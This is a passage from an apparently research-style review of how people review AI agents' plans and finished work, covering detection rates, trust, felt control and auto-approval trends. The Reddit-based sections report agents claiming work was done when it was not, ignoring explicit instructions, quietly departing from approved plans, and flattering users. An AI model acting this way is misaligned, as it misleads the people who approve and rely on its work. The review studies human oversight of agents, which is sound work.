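The paper gives percentages. The counts for the third study follow from its accuracy figures and average confidence scores.

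The specification looks best in the second study, but each summary came with its own questions, and the specification's may have been easier. People also took longest with it, almost nine minutes per question compared with six and a half for the others. In some cases the researchers accepted "insufficient information" as a correct verdict.

The third study was better controlled because the researchers balanced the questions across the two displays. Overall accuracy rose from 73% to 77% with the new display, a difference of two judgments out of 48. Both came from fewer false alarms, and people caught the same number of wrong answers with either display.

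When participants caught an error, they did so faster with the new display, taking 230 seconds on average instead of 271, although with so few people the difference could be chance. Their confidence also rose, and it rose most among those who accepted a wrong answer, from 3.6 out of 7 with the ordinary record to 4.8 with the new display. Measuring only speed and confidence would therefore have made the redesign look like a success.

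The display may have contributed to the false confidence because it repeated the agent's mistakes. The researchers prepared it by hand, following the agent's own account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly claimed to have met appeared with a green tick.

Twelve people are too few to rule out a useful improvement or some harm. Participants could also use the browser freely, and many did the task themselves, which may have hidden a difference between the displays. Several said they wouldn't go to that much trouble in everyday life, so ordinary users may catch fewer errors than these participants, who caught half.

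### How plan review compares

The three kinds of review differ in ways that should affect how many errors people find:

| | Permission prompt | Plan | Record of finished work |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Number of decisions | Dozens or hundreds a day | Usually one per task, plus revisions | Usually one per task |
| Length of text | Often a single line | A few lines to several hundred words | Every step, often with screenshots |
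| What the reader already knows | The task, but often not why the agent needs this command | The request, which they have usually just written | The request, perhaps written some time ago |
| Is the result visible? | No | No | Yes |

Plan readers have a clear advantage because they make few decisions. Someone who sees three plans a day has less chance to develop a habit of clicking through than someone who sees 200 prompts. Plan readers also seem to find something to change more often, since Claude Code's users reject 39% of plans, which gives them a reason to keep reading. But making few decisions doesn't guarantee attention, as Anthropic's testers missed 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session.

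A user reading a plan also has more information than one reading a permission prompt. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares what different approval requests show and ranks plans and previews of file changes as the most informative, with single-line commands among the least. For example, approving "python3 setup.py" allows whatever is in that script, which the command doesn't show. A plan at least says in ordinary language what the agent intends to do, and the user can compare it with a request they still remember clearly. Hossain and colleagues' results suggest that this comparison matters, because people did better when they could see the restriction next to the action.

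Errors are easier to miss in a plan than in a one-line permission prompt because a plan is longer. A prompt takes a few seconds to read, so people who miss an error in one mostly either didn't look or didn't understand it. In a plan of several hundred words, a person can read carefully and still miss the one sentence that matters, as participants did with the aquarium record. However, plans are usually much shorter than such records.

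A plan reader's main disadvantage is not seeing the result, because many errors don't exist yet at the planning stage. Even the best plan reader would have missed the errors in the aquarium and invoice tasks. The aquarium plan would have said "find the ticket prices", which is correct, and the agent began guessing only when it couldn't find one. The invoice plan could likewise have been sound before the agent read the supplier's note.

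A list of sensible steps can mislead people even when the flaw is in the plan itself. The charity secretary, for example, could approve a mailing plan with no opt-out step because the steps it does include seem logical. The flowchart was the summary most like a plan, because it showed what the agent did and in what order, and people caught the fewest wrong answers with it. This comparison is weak because the questions differed, but when participants accepted a wrong answer, they often said that the process looked reasonable. One wrote that "the steps it followed from the plan seem logical".

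The 13.6% rate for permission prompts is probably too low for plans, at least when the flaw contradicts the request and the reader knows the subject. The rate of roughly one half for finished work may be closer, but people there had the answer in front of them and several minutes to check it. For flaws that depend on how the agent works internally, 13.6% could still be about right. In *Plan-Then-Execute*, people distrusted only 13% of the imperfect plans.

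People who are careful at one checkpoint may not be careful at the others. In the survey behind *From Delegation to Action Approval*, careful code reviewers were not significantly less likely than other developers to approve some actions without a close look.

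## What interviews and observation show about how people read plans

Experienced developers describe planning with an agent as a negotiation in which they question the plan, add detail and ask for another version. Some later use the finished plan as evidence that the agent did the work properly. This habit is risky because an agent can write a good plan and then do something else, and researchers can't detect the habit from an approval rate.

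### What developers look for and change

Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed 17 developers, 12 of them fellow Microsoft employees, in July and August 2025. Thirteen of the developers had at least seven years of programming experience.

The developers wanted to settle the design before the agent wrote any code, because a plan is easier to change than code. They checked how data would move through the program, what its main parts were and how those fitted together. When there were several ways to solve a problem, one developer told the agent which to use and reminded it of the company's coding practices. Another asked why the agent had proposed two classes (units of code) and arranged the folders in a particular way. These questions resemble the assumptions prompt that Ghosh and colleagues tested, but the developer asked them unprompted.

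Many of the changes developers described added detail. One gave the example of a journey from X to Y with a break at T. Given a brief description, the agent may only add T to the route, when the program needs a setting for the length of the break. Another developer, when unable to explain something in words, wrote the few most important lines of code and put them in the plan.

The developers also split large tasks into small ones they could test separately. One had learned not to give an agent a whole project unsupervised, because it would make an important technical decision, forget it hours later and choose something different. But the developers found it hard to judge how much detail an agent needed. One specified the programming language even when it seemed obvious, and another wondered when all this guidance would cancel out the benefit of using an agent.

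On production software, the agent usually finished each small task within about a minute, and the developers rarely watched it work. A plan for a minute's work is short, and the developer soon sees the result. People who delegate much longer tasks may read plans differently, a limitation Dhanorkar and colleagues acknowledge.

Other research also suggests that developers put a lot of effort into planning. Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026), in *The Work Behind Delegation*, watched 19 experienced developers work on their own projects for about 40 minutes each and had them draw a diagram of how they supervised the agent. The researchers then used the resulting framework to analyse Reddit discussions, and found that developers there kept supervision manageable partly by concentrating effort on planning and partly by having other agents do some of the supervising. The diagrams are weaker evidence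 that planning matters, because the researchers first showed participants an older framework that begins with a stage called "Plan".

*Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025) combines 13 field observations with a survey of 99 experienced developers. It concludes that these developers plan before implementing anything and validate everything an agent produces. The interviews by Dhanorkar and colleagues suggest that the checking is often less thorough.

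### Treating the plan as proof of the work

Dhanorkar and colleagues report that five of the 17 developers relied on the plan when they reviewed finished work. These developers assumed that the agent had followed the plan and judged the output by how good the plan seemed. This saves a lot of effort, since several participants found it slow and difficult to read code they hadn't written.

One of the five said that he looked at the plan, mentioned anything he disliked and didn't care what the agent did "in between". Another, the developer who had seen an agent forget its own decisions, tried to keep agents on track by writing specifications and breaking them into a detailed plan of tasks that they could "blindly follow" to get the right output.

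Despite these quotations, the developers may still have looked at the code. The first man also said that only what the agent had done in the end mattered, so he may have skipped the intermediate steps but checked the result. A third member of the group said he had reviewed every line of a feature written in Go, a language he hadn't known a month earlier. The developers probably used the shortcut for some tasks and not others, but the researchers didn't observe them at work and can't say how often.

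*Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) includes an example of how the shortcut can fail. A Reddit user discovered that an agent had not properly updated one of 15 files, although it had reported the work as done. The agent had written a function that no other code used. If the user had approved a plan that listed all 15 files, rereading it would not have exposed the mistake, because the plan would have been correct and the agent's report would have matched it. Dhanorkar and colleagues found another shortcut, which was to rely on test results instead of reading the code. That might not have exposed the mistake either, if the test ran the function on its own.

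### How often agents depart from plans

Mittal and colleagues collected 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities, written between January 2025 and June 2026. A language model searched them for cases in which an agent had handled a task in a way the user didn't expect. It found 6,623, including these:

| Complaint | Reports | Share of all reports |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The agent ignored an explicit instruction | 863 | 13.0% |
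| The agent departed from the agreed or expected course | 763 | 11.5% |
| The agent made a plan the user didn't expect or want | 117 | 1.8% |
| The agent kept to a plan that events had made unsuitable | 35 | 0.5% |

One user complained that they had approved a plan and the agent then quietly did "something else". Reports of agents departing from the expected course outnumber reports of bad plans by more than six to one, but this doesn't mean that execution goes wrong six times as often as planning. Bad plans may be underreported, because users who spot one can ask for a new plan without posting about it, and users who miss the flaw may blame the execution. The reported departures also include some from plans that the user had never formally approved.

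The last row shows that an agent should sometimes depart from its plan. If the charity's spreadsheet turns out to be a year out of date, the secretary would not want the agent to keep using it. A user who compares the work with the plan therefore has to judge whether any difference is an error.

Agents may be getting better at following plans. The four kinds of complaint in the table together fell from 31% of reports to 21% over the 18 months. But these are shares, so part of the fall could come from growth in other complaints, such as agents that keep running without making progress.

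In *From Plan to Action*, Hirzel and Jabbarvand (2026) studied the same problem without relying on users to notice it. They analysed 21,120 runs of a coding agent, using four language models and eight variations of the plan. The agent sometimes violated its plan, and periodic reminders could reduce the violations and improve the results. It did worse with a poor plan than with no plan. So reading the plan is worthwhile, but it can't replace checking the work. The agent received these plans as instructions, so it might have behaved differently with plans it had written itself.

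### When people start or stop checking

The developers interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues checked more closely when more was at stake. One let agents "run wild" on prototypes meant only for a demonstration. Another read and approved every line of serious software, because colleagues would make decisions that relied on him understanding the code.

Developers also checked less when they were less familiar with the subject. One said she usually had to trust the model when it used a library she had never worked with. Another gave the same prompt to two agents and felt more confident if they agreed, although two agents can easily make the same mistake. A developer in an unfamiliar area may therefore approve a technical plan without being able to judge it, and this is when a second opinion from someone who knows the subject would be most useful.

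Bad experiences can prompt people to start reviewing plans. In July and August 2026, Mittal and colleagues asked 73 frequent users of agents to respond to descriptions of failures and say how they would change their habits. One participant described stopping an agent that had over-engineered a change. This user now tells agents not to write code until the scope is agreed, and requires approval before an agent expands the task. For failures that participants had experienced, the most common long-term response was to change the instructions (36%). When an agent had misreported its work, people more often turned to checking by hand.

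The study provides little evidence about when people stop checking. Participants who had experienced a failure rated it as less serious than did those who had only imagined it, and they were more willing to delegate again. They may have got used to failures and relaxed, or they may have found workable remedies. The study also included only people who still used agents, so it would have missed anyone who had stopped using them because of a failure.

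Knowing about the risks doesn't necessarily make people more careful. In the survey for *From Delegation to Action Approval*, developers who were aware of security or privacy incidents or concerning practices approved agents' actions without a close look more often than other developers. This may be because heavy users both hear about more incidents and approve more actions quickly. The question was about individual actions, so the result is only indirect evidence about plans.

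### What people change when they know something is wrong

In normal plan review, the user has to notice a problem before fixing it. In *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems*, Epperson, Fourney and colleagues (2025) in effect studied only the fixing. They built AGDebugger, a tool that lets a developer rewind a team of agents to an earlier point, edit a message and run the team again from there.

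In the main part of the study, eight people from Microsoft each had 30 minutes to repair a run that had produced a wrong answer. They received a list of errors that six earlier participants had found. In one task, the agents had to find the player with the most walks for the New York Yankees baseball team in 1977 and report how many "at bats" he had, another batting statistic. A lead agent gave instructions to the others, including one that browsed the web.

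The participants made 24 edits, which the researchers sorted into three kinds:

| Kind of edit | Number | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| More specific instructions | 14 | Sort the table by walks and report the at bats in the first row |
| A simpler task | 5 | Identify the player with the most walks, and leave the at bats for later |
| A changed goal or plan | 5 | Consider using a Python library to look up old baseball statistics |

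The researchers describe the last kind as modifying "the goal of the plan", but in their example the participant changed only the method, not the question. Another participant changed the web address the agents were going to visit.

A large share of the edits added detail, which fits what developers said in the interviews. In *Plan-Then-Execute*, by contrast, more than half of the recorded changes to the outline were deletions. The most likely reason for the difference is that the debugging participants knew where the agents had failed, often because an instruction was too vague, while the crowd workers in *Plan-Then-Execute* had no list of known failures.

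Only two of the eight participants got the agents to produce the right answer. One suggested solving the problem with code, and the other simplified the work on a web page. Both had edited messages early in the run. Epperson and colleagues suggest that later edits had less effect because the agents still had all the earlier messages to draw on. This slightly favours plan review, which happens before other messages have accumulated, but the evidence comes from only two people.

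Participants also struggled because they didn't know how the agents worked. Some told the browsing agent to visit three websites before answering, which a human assistant could have done easily, but the agent could handle only one task per instruction. *Plan-Then-Execute* reports a similar problem with its rule of one action per step. Because a language model can respond differently each time, participants often couldn't tell whether an edit had made a difference.

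Even finding the errors took a long time. In the first part of the study, participants read for about 10 of their 15 minutes before trying an edit. The run for the baseball question contained 71 messages and more than 6,000 words. Most plans are far shorter, but like the run, they don't show which step will fail.

### Errors that a scientist caught during X-ray experiments

Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation*, kept a complete record of real work, whereas the interviews depend on memory and the debugging study gave people a failed run. In three sessions totalling more than 50 hours at a laboratory in New York State, one scientist directed a lead agent and four specialist agents that ran the instrument, analysed the data, chose where to measure next and displayed the results.

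Afterwards, language models went through the messages and identified who had introduced each error and who had first caught it:

| Session | Specialist agents' errors | Caught by the scientist | Lead agent's errors | Caught by the scientist |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 24 | 3 (12%) | 53 | 12 (23%) |
| Second | 64 | 8 (12%) | 73 | 4 (5%) |
| Third | 57 | 15 (26%) | 64 | 11 (17%) |

The scientist caught 19%, 9% and 21% of the agents' combined errors. The agents caught the rest, including many of their own.

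These percentages are not detection rates, because the record leaves out errors that everyone missed. The scientist's true detection rate could therefore be lower. But when an agent corrected an error quickly, the scientist had no chance to find it. The classification is also imperfect, although two models from another company each confirmed about four-fifths of the error histories.

The scientist was most useful when a result looked physically wrong. In one case, the measurements had drifted towards the wrong structure of the two in the sample. In another, the analysis had calculated an orientation where the data contained no valid signal. The agents more often found problems by reading code and logs.

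The clearest case also shows that a good plan doesn't guarantee good work. The team had set the minimum distance between measurements to 0.01 mm, and the lead agent confirmed the setting. But the scientist saw on the display that the measurements were still on a 0.05 mm grid. The program wasn't applying the setting correctly, and a specialist agent fixed the problem. Anyone who had checked only the plan or the settings would have missed the error.

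Luthra and colleagues don't separate planning errors from execution errors, so we can't tell what share of planning errors the scientist caught. The distance setting and the calculation without a valid signal were both execution errors. The drift towards the wrong structure is the closest to a planning error, because it came from a bias in how the agents chose the next measurement, but the scientist noticed it from where the measurements went. None of the catches the paper describes came from reading a plan before work began.

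Some mistakes were in the scientist's own instructions, such as a wrong data folder and a value that was off by a factor of ten. The agents caught 19 of the scientist's 21 recorded errors. Discussion before work starts can therefore also help by letting the agent question the user, a benefit that counting rejected plans would miss.

### Where people's accounts and the records disagree

In the interviews, five of 17 developers said they judge code by its plan. That share can't be generalized to all developers, because the researchers chose experienced, frequent users and counted what came up in conversation. Someone who didn't mention the habit may still have it.

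To test how well people remember failures, Mittal and colleagues asked 73 participants to recall a time when an agent hadn't met their expectations, before showing them any examples. Only 36 described a specific case that counted as a delegation failure, and the answers together covered 14 of the study's 23 categories. When participants later read examples, each category was familiar to at least some of them from experience. Of the 16 people asked about excessive flattery or apology, 13 had encountered it, but nobody had mentioned it unprompted. The number of people who had experienced a type of failure had essentially no relationship to how often participants recalled it or how often it was reported on Reddit.

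Surveys reach more people, but they have other problems. *From Delegation to Action Approval* received 583 survey submissions and kept only 203. It excluded 251 because people had completed the survey too quickly, and the text of five submissions identified the respondent as a bot or language model. Even if the remaining answers are honest, they may be inaccurate. The paper cites earlier research in which experienced developers believed AI tools had made them faster, although they had taken 19% longer.

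In interviews, developers say they go back and forth with agents over plans, and the logs partly support this, since Claude Code users often reject plans. But planning sounds more routine in the interviews than in the logs. At most about one in six of the Claude Code sessions that Baumann and colleagues collected included a formal plan. In the other sessions, some developers may have planned in ordinary conversation, which that count would miss, or had tasks too small to need a plan.

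The studies conflict more sharply over how carefully people check. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* describes developers as validating everything, but most people in Ghosh and colleagues' think-aloud sessions did not start by reading the plan. Atlassian's engineers approved a plan for most issues, although their survey answers about the plans were lukewarm. These comparisons involve different people, tasks or questions, so they don't prove that anyone misreported their habits. To test that, researchers would have to compare what developers say about reviewing plans with logs of the same developers' work, which nobody seems to have done.

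## How reviewing plans affects trust and the sense of control

People who can edit an AI system's steps say they have more control over it, but the two main experiments on this found no clear improvement in these users' results. Studies often merge feeling in control of an agent, trusting it and relying on it, although the three are different.

### Trust, reliance and felt control

Stated trust is how much people say they trust a system. Researchers usually measure it with rating scales, for example by asking people to rate how reliable and trustworthy an agent seems from one to seven. The answers can reflect things other than the quality of the agent's work. One participant in *Plan-Then-Execute* found part of the system user-friendly but "very robotic, which makes it difficult to trust".

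Reliance is behavior, which researchers measure by how often people accept a system's output, how much they change it, or whether they choose to use the system at all.

Studies also use rating scales to measure felt control, a person's belief that they can influence what the system does, but people understand it differently. When *Shaping AI's Beliefs Before It Generates* (2026) asked participants what a sense of agency meant to them in creative work with AI, six mentioned control over the process, four control over decisions, and three ownership. Making a system easier to use also does not necessarily make people feel more in control. *DimSteer* (2026) gave 16 people sliders for adjusting the style of a text. Fourteen said the sliders took less effort than the alternative, but only nine felt they had more control.

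It is hard to tell from a click on "approve" whether a user trusts the agent. The charity secretary might distrust the agent but approve its plan because the office is about to close, or trust it but still read every step because the mailing matters. *Human-Aware Agentic Driving* (2026) describes a similar ambiguity in a car that prompts its driver to look at some roadworks. The driver glances up and says "I'm ready", which could express confidence in the car, readiness to take over or simple compliance.

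### Why review could make people more critical or more accepting

Reviewing plans could make people more critical by directing their attention to errors. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (2026) cites earlier findings that people whose only role is to correct a system can underrate its accuracy and trust it less. This fits *Plan-Then-Execute*, where people who could edit the plans were less confident in them.

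But people may also be more accepting of something they helped to shape. The same 2026 paper describes research on a tool that recommends academic citations. People who could adjust how the tool weighted its criteria considered the same recommendations more relevant and tended to accept recommendations immediately after making an adjustment.

The two findings are compatible, because correcting a system mostly shows people its mistakes, whereas adjusting its criteria lets them express a preference. Plan review can involve both. A secretary who has to add the missing opt-out step learns that the agent can forget a requirement, while one who only asks for a friendlier invitation sees no such mistake and may like the plan better for having changed it.

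### People accept an algorithm more readily if they can adjust it

The classic evidence for greater acceptance comes from *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016). Algorithm aversion is people's tendency to abandon an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even if they would make bigger ones themselves. It isn't a general dislike of algorithms. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) argue in *Algorithm appreciation* that people often prefer algorithmic judgment to human judgment, and Dietvorst and colleagues had already found that most people chose an algorithm when they knew nothing about its performance.

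In the first experiment, 288 people predicted how 20 real high-school students had ranked on a maths test, using nine facts about each student. A statistical model also predicted the rankings, and the participants knew it was wrong by 17.5 percentiles on average. Most had to decide in advance whether to use the model's predictions or only their own, and could earn a bonus of up to $5 for accuracy. The second experiment repeated this online with 816 people and varied how much they could adjust the model.

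| What people could change | Chose the model |
| --- | --- |
| First experiment: nothing | 32% |
| First experiment: any 10 of the 20 predictions | 73% |
| First experiment: every prediction, by up to 10 percentiles | 76% |
| Second experiment: nothing | 47% |
| Second experiment: every prediction, by up to 10 percentiles | 71% |
| Second experiment: every prediction, by up to 5 percentiles | 71% |
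| Second experiment: every prediction, by up to 2 percentiles | 68% |

People chose the model almost as often when they could adjust its predictions by up to two percentiles as when they could adjust them by up to ten, even though two percentiles is very little for a model that is typically wrong by 17.5. They also used only part of the adjustment they were allowed, changing predictions by an average of five percentiles when the limit was ten and 1.3 when it was two.

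These participants chose before using the model, so the results show the appeal of being able to make changes, not the effect of having made them. In a third experiment, 818 people first used the model for ten predictions. Half had to accept its predictions unchanged, and the others could adjust them. Those who could adjust the predictions were more satisfied with the process, though not significantly more confident in it. After learning how accurate they had been, everyone chose a method for ten more predictions. Of those who had been able to make adjustments, 30% chose to use the model without changes, compared with 12% of those who had not been able to.

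So taking part seems to have made people more willing to leave the model alone afterwards. But part of the difference may be because people in the group that couldn't adjust made no predictions in the first round, so they never found out how inaccurate their own judgment was.

People did better when they could adjust the model mainly because they used it more, not because they improved it. In the first round of the third experiment, people who could change the predictions freely made significantly larger errors than those who couldn't change them. In the second round, people who relied only on their own judgment were wrong by 24.5 percentiles on average, compared with 18.2 for those who used the unmodified model and 17.9 for those who could adjust it by up to ten percentiles. The last two figures do not differ significantly.

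If plans work the same way, an edit button could make people more willing to accept an agent's plans, even if they rarely use it. That would help if the agent plans better than they do. But the participants committed to the model's bad predictions as well as its good ones, and greater acceptance of an unreliable agent's plans would mean more overreliance. Edits to plans also have no equivalent of the two-percentile limit, since deleting one line of the charity's plan could change who receives the invitation.

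Another result suggests that people might be drawn to a plan because they see it before they have thought about the task. In the first experiment, one group saw each of the model's predictions before making their own and could use it however they liked. Their predictions differed from the model's by about 8 percentiles on average. Another group had to either accept the model's predictions unchanged or rely on their own, which they made without seeing the model's. Their predictions differed from the model's by about 19 percentiles. Dietvorst and colleagues suggest that the first group anchored on the model's number, which made their predictions better because the model was more accurate than they were. A secretary who reads the agent's five steps before making their own list may anchor on them in the same way, but the agent's plan is missing a step.

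In a further experiment, being able to adjust predictions also made people more willing to use those made by another person. Allowing changes of up to five percentiles raised the share who used the predictions from 21% to 41% when they came from a person, and from 46% to 69% when they came from an algorithm.

### Cocoa: planning research with an agent

The experiments with the forecasting model measured reliance, whereas studies of editable plans have more often measured how much control people feel they have. *Cocoa* (Feng, Pu and colleagues, 2024) tested an agent that works inside a researcher's project document. The agent proposes a plan for a task such as finding and summarising papers, and the researcher can edit, add or delete steps, or take on any step themselves. They can also run one step at a time, correct its output and then revise the rest of the plan.

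Sixteen computer-science researchers each did one task with Cocoa and one with a chat window that used the same underlying agent. The tasks were open questions from their own projects, which makes the study more realistic than most. Afterwards, they rated both systems on five-point scales:

| | Chat (median) | Cocoa (median) | *p* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easy to steer towards something helpful | 3 | 4 | 0.005 |
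| Easy to use | 4.5 | 4 | 1.0 |
| Generally useful | 3.5 | 3.5 | 0.7 |

None of the 16 participants rated Cocoa as harder to steer than the chat. Judging by the test result, roughly eight to ten rated it easier, and the others rated both the same. That is a consistent effect for such a small study, but participants did not rate Cocoa higher for usefulness. Feng and colleagues did not have anyone independently judge the quality of the work.

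The participants edited 28 of the 86 steps they completed (33%), reassigned 15, added 12 and deleted four. They spent 34% of their time passively reading output, compared with 54% in the chat. However, the study had no planted errors, so it can't show whether they also checked better.

It is also hard to say how much of users' sense of control came from reviewing the plan. Cocoa let users edit the plan before it ran, pause between steps and correct the agent's results, while the chat system it was compared with offered none of these. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that a comparison system with an editable plan but no step-by-step execution would have helped separate the causes. The interviews suggest that the later corrections mattered a lot. One participant valued being able to go back to a particular step and change it, which was difficult in a long chat.

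Seven of the participants then used Cocoa for a week. In the lab, most had given every step to the agent, partly out of curiosity and because time was short. During the week they kept more steps for themselves, especially writing and decisions about the direction of the research. One was happy to let the agent summarise papers but often kept the last step, which involved the project's main new idea, and said they didn't trust the agent with something nobody had done before. With more experience, these users came to trust the agent with some steps and not others, although people who volunteer for a second study probably liked the system more than average.

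### Data analysis with editable steps and assumptions

Kazemitabaar, Williams and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Steering and Verification in AI-Assisted Data Analysis with Interactive Task Decomposition*, compared a chat system with two editable ones and checked whether people got the right answer. The "stepwise" system showed its assumptions and code for one step at a time. The "phasewise" system first listed its assumptions about the whole task, then a plan, then the code, and users could edit all three. The phasewise system is closer to ordinary plan review.

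Eighteen people who regularly analysed data in Python did two tasks with each system. One task was to find the five highest-rated products by Nivea. The AI overlooked Nivea's sub-brands and failed to clean up the ratings column. The researchers had chosen and altered the tasks so that the AI always failed without help, and told participants they were responsible for finding and correcting its mistakes.

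People felt significantly more in control with both editable systems than with the chat. The effect size was *d* = 0.42 for each, or a little under half a standard deviation. They also found it easier to step in and fix something, with *d* = 0.55 for the phasewise system and 1.05 for the stepwise one. But their results did not differ significantly:

| | Chat | Stepwise | Phasewise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
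| Average time per task | 9 min | 10 min | 11 min |
| Hints needed about remaining errors | 13 | 8 | 10 |
| Attempts never completed correctly, out of 36 | 1 | 4 | 2 |

In 31 of the 108 attempts, the participant said the task was done while errors remained. Attempts with the editable systems needed fewer hints, but more of them never reached a correct result. The results therefore don't consistently favour the editable systems, though 18 people are too few to rule out a real improvement.

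Participants' comments support both of the opposing expectations. One was more critical of assumptions they could edit, and said they would "just go with it" when the chat showed assumptions they couldn't edit. Another felt less need to validate the final result after inspecting each step. That is reasonable if the inspections were good, but an error missed early on could then remain in the final result. A third wanted to see the code even if the plan looked fine, because they expected the code to contain errors.

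### How oversight of Claude Code changes with experience

Both experiments lasted only a few hours per person, apart from Cocoa's week of use. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) has much more data on what happens as people get used to an agent. About 20% of sessions ran on full auto-approval, meaning the agent never stopped to ask permission for an action, among users with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions, and over 40% did among users with about 750. Interruptions also became more common, rising from 5% of turns (a turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops) among users with around ten sessions to about 9% among more experienced users.

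Anthropic interprets this as a change in how users supervise the agent. New users approve each action in advance, so they have little need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent work and interrupt it when something goes wrong. The company sees the gradual rise in auto-approval as a sign of growing trust.

The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* is more sceptical, noting that interruptions rose only slightly and that even experienced users let more than 90% of turns pass without intervening. Anthropic's own figures on why users interrupt strengthen this objection, since only 32% of interruptions were to supply missing technical context or corrections. Others happened because the agent was slow or stuck, or because the user had already got enough help. If the 32% also holds for experienced users, they interrupt to correct the agent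 or give it context in only about 3% of turns.

A low interruption rate doesn't prove neglect, though. Half of all turns last less than about 45 seconds, and waiting for the agent to finish before telling it what to change doesn't count as an interruption. As with approval rates, we can't tell whether 9% is too low without knowing how many turns went wrong.

The move to auto-approval probably doesn't explain all of the rise in interruptions. If experience changed only the share of auto-approved sessions, and these sessions had as many turns as the others, the overall rate would rise from 5% to 9% only if users interrupted 21% of turns in auto-approved sessions and 1% in the rest. A large gap is plausible, because someone who sees a permission prompt can refuse there instead of interrupting, but this one seems too large. Experienced users probably differ in other ways too. Anthropic suggests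 that they may take on harder tasks, which need more human input.

The rise in auto-approval also has several possible causes. Manual approval was the default at the time, so some people may have been changing a setting they never liked. Fatigue is another possible cause, since Anthropic describes turning off all permission prompts as a way to avoid it. Someone who turned them off out of boredom would look the same in the logs as someone who had come to trust the agent, and might also interrupt more often afterwards because they could no longer refuse an action when prompted. In interviews and a survey by Salerno and colleagues, how closely people monitored an agent depended on trust, how risky the task felt, time and fatigue, so several of these causes could affect the same person.

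The most experienced users may also have differed from other users from the start. The auto-approval figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published them five months later, so a person had to average about five sessions a day to reach 750. People who use an agent that heavily may have always preferred auto-approval, while people who distrusted the agent may have stopped using it.

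There is some evidence that greater trust was justified, at least inside Anthropic. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on employees' hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. However, a Claude model judged which sessions had succeeded, and Anthropic's employees know the product unusually well.

A change in how users supervise the agent, combined with some earned trust, could explain all these figures, but so could fatigue combined with harder tasks. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by checking whether experienced users interrupt when the agent has actually made a mistake. The study also doesn't report how people treated plans. A user who reads a plan carefully and then auto-approves every action would count as having given up manual approval, although they may have shifted their effort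 to where it is most useful.

### Wanting detail at first and less later

*What Are You Doing?* (Kirmayr, Wennmacher and colleagues, 2026) asked people how an assistant should behave as they get to know it. The 45 participants, recruited through a car company, sat in a mock-up of a car and made requests to a voice assistant. In one task, the assistant had to find a contact's address in an e-mail, plan the route and add a charging stop if the battery would run low. One version worked silently and gave a full answer at the end, while the other announced its steps and results as it went.

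Participants put slightly more trust in the version that announced its steps, by about 0.3 points on a seven-point scale (*d* = 0.38, *p* = 0.042). In interviews, they said they would want a lot of detail at first and less once the assistant had proved reliable. They would want more detail again for unfamiliar, ambiguous or risky requests, such as sending e-mails, but were happy for the assistant to choose a fast-food stop without asking.

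It would be sensible for people to treat plans this way, skimming the routine ones and saving their attention for those that are new or could do harm. But the participants were predicting their own behaviour after about an hour with a scripted assistant that never failed. The survey for *From Delegation to Action Approval* suggests that people may be less selective in practice.

According to *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025), agents that started work without confirming what the user wanted could reduce trust, particularly when the task depended on personal preferences. Some participants asked for a way to pause or stop the agent.

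### When felt control is an illusion

Felt control is an illusion if people's actions influence the outcome less than they believe. The study by Kirmayr and colleagues shows how people can feel more in control without gaining influence. The version of the assistant that announced its steps scored higher on a scale covering perceived control and predictability (*d* = 0.47). But both versions followed a fixed script, so the announcements gave participants no more power over what happened. They did make the assistant more predictable, which is useful in itself and may explain the whole increase. Still, users who watch an agent list its steps could believe they have more control than they do.

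Controls sometimes don't work as users expect. Kazemitabaar and colleagues report that the model occasionally seemed to ignore an edited assumption. Changing an early part of the analysis could also erase the user's edits further down, which surprised one participant. The researchers say they measured perceived control and that future work should measure actual control.

Alternatively, the control may work, but people may not know when to use it. In *Plan-Then-Execute*, being able to edit plans did not improve calibrated trust. Similarly, the redesigned display in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* raised confidence without meaningfully improving accuracy.

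Just having options seems to be enough to make users feel in control. Users of the writing assistant in *From Use to Oversight* (2026) said they felt in control because they could ask for suggestions when they wanted, edit the text and reject anything they didn't like. They did have that control, and writers can usually tell whether they like a sentence. Someone approving a database migration may have the same options without being able to judge what they are approving.

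A direct test would give one group a working plan editor and another group an editor whose changes the agent discards. If both groups felt equally in control, ratings of felt control would be weak evidence of whether an editor works. Nobody appears to have published such a test for agents' plans.

### Who is responsible after approval

These studies barely address who should answer for the result once a user has approved a plan, and none measured whether approving makes people feel responsible. Kazemitabaar and colleagues came closest by explicitly telling participants that they were responsible for the AI's mistakes, but participants still declared success too early in 29% of attempts. The study had no group without that instruction, so it can't show whether the instruction helped.

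Feng and colleagues note that responsibility becomes harder to trace as agents act more independently. They argue that showing the plan in advance helps, because people can check it for possible harm and take over risky steps, such as those involving passwords. They are less supportive of asking for approval of every new step, which could reduce the user's role to repetitive rubber-stamping. Anthropic likewise argues that having a person approve actions isn't enough for effective oversight, and that rules requiring approval of every action would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. The company sells the agent, so it has a commercial interest in fewer interruptions, but the results on permission prompts support its argument.

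Salerno and colleagues recommend that permission systems separate what an agent may do from what the user asked for, and keep the limits in place if the agent changes its plan. The same distinction helps in assigning responsibility. If the charity's secretary approves a plan with no opt-out step, it seems fair to assign them part of the blame, because they had the request and the plan side by side and could have noticed the omission. If the plan included the step and the agent skipped it, the secretary approved something the agent didn't do. To tell the two cases apart afterwards, the charity would need a record of both the approved plan and the agent's actions.

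## Whether plan review improves results enough to repay the time

Carbowitz and Kumar report in *SPOQ* (2026) that human help with planning raised the share of tests that AI-written software passed from 96.5% to 99.75%. But they don't say who the humans were or how long they spent, so it's unclear whether the help was worth the time. Other studies of human involvement in planning have similar gaps. A break-even rule can at least show which quantities matter and how good a reviewer has to be.

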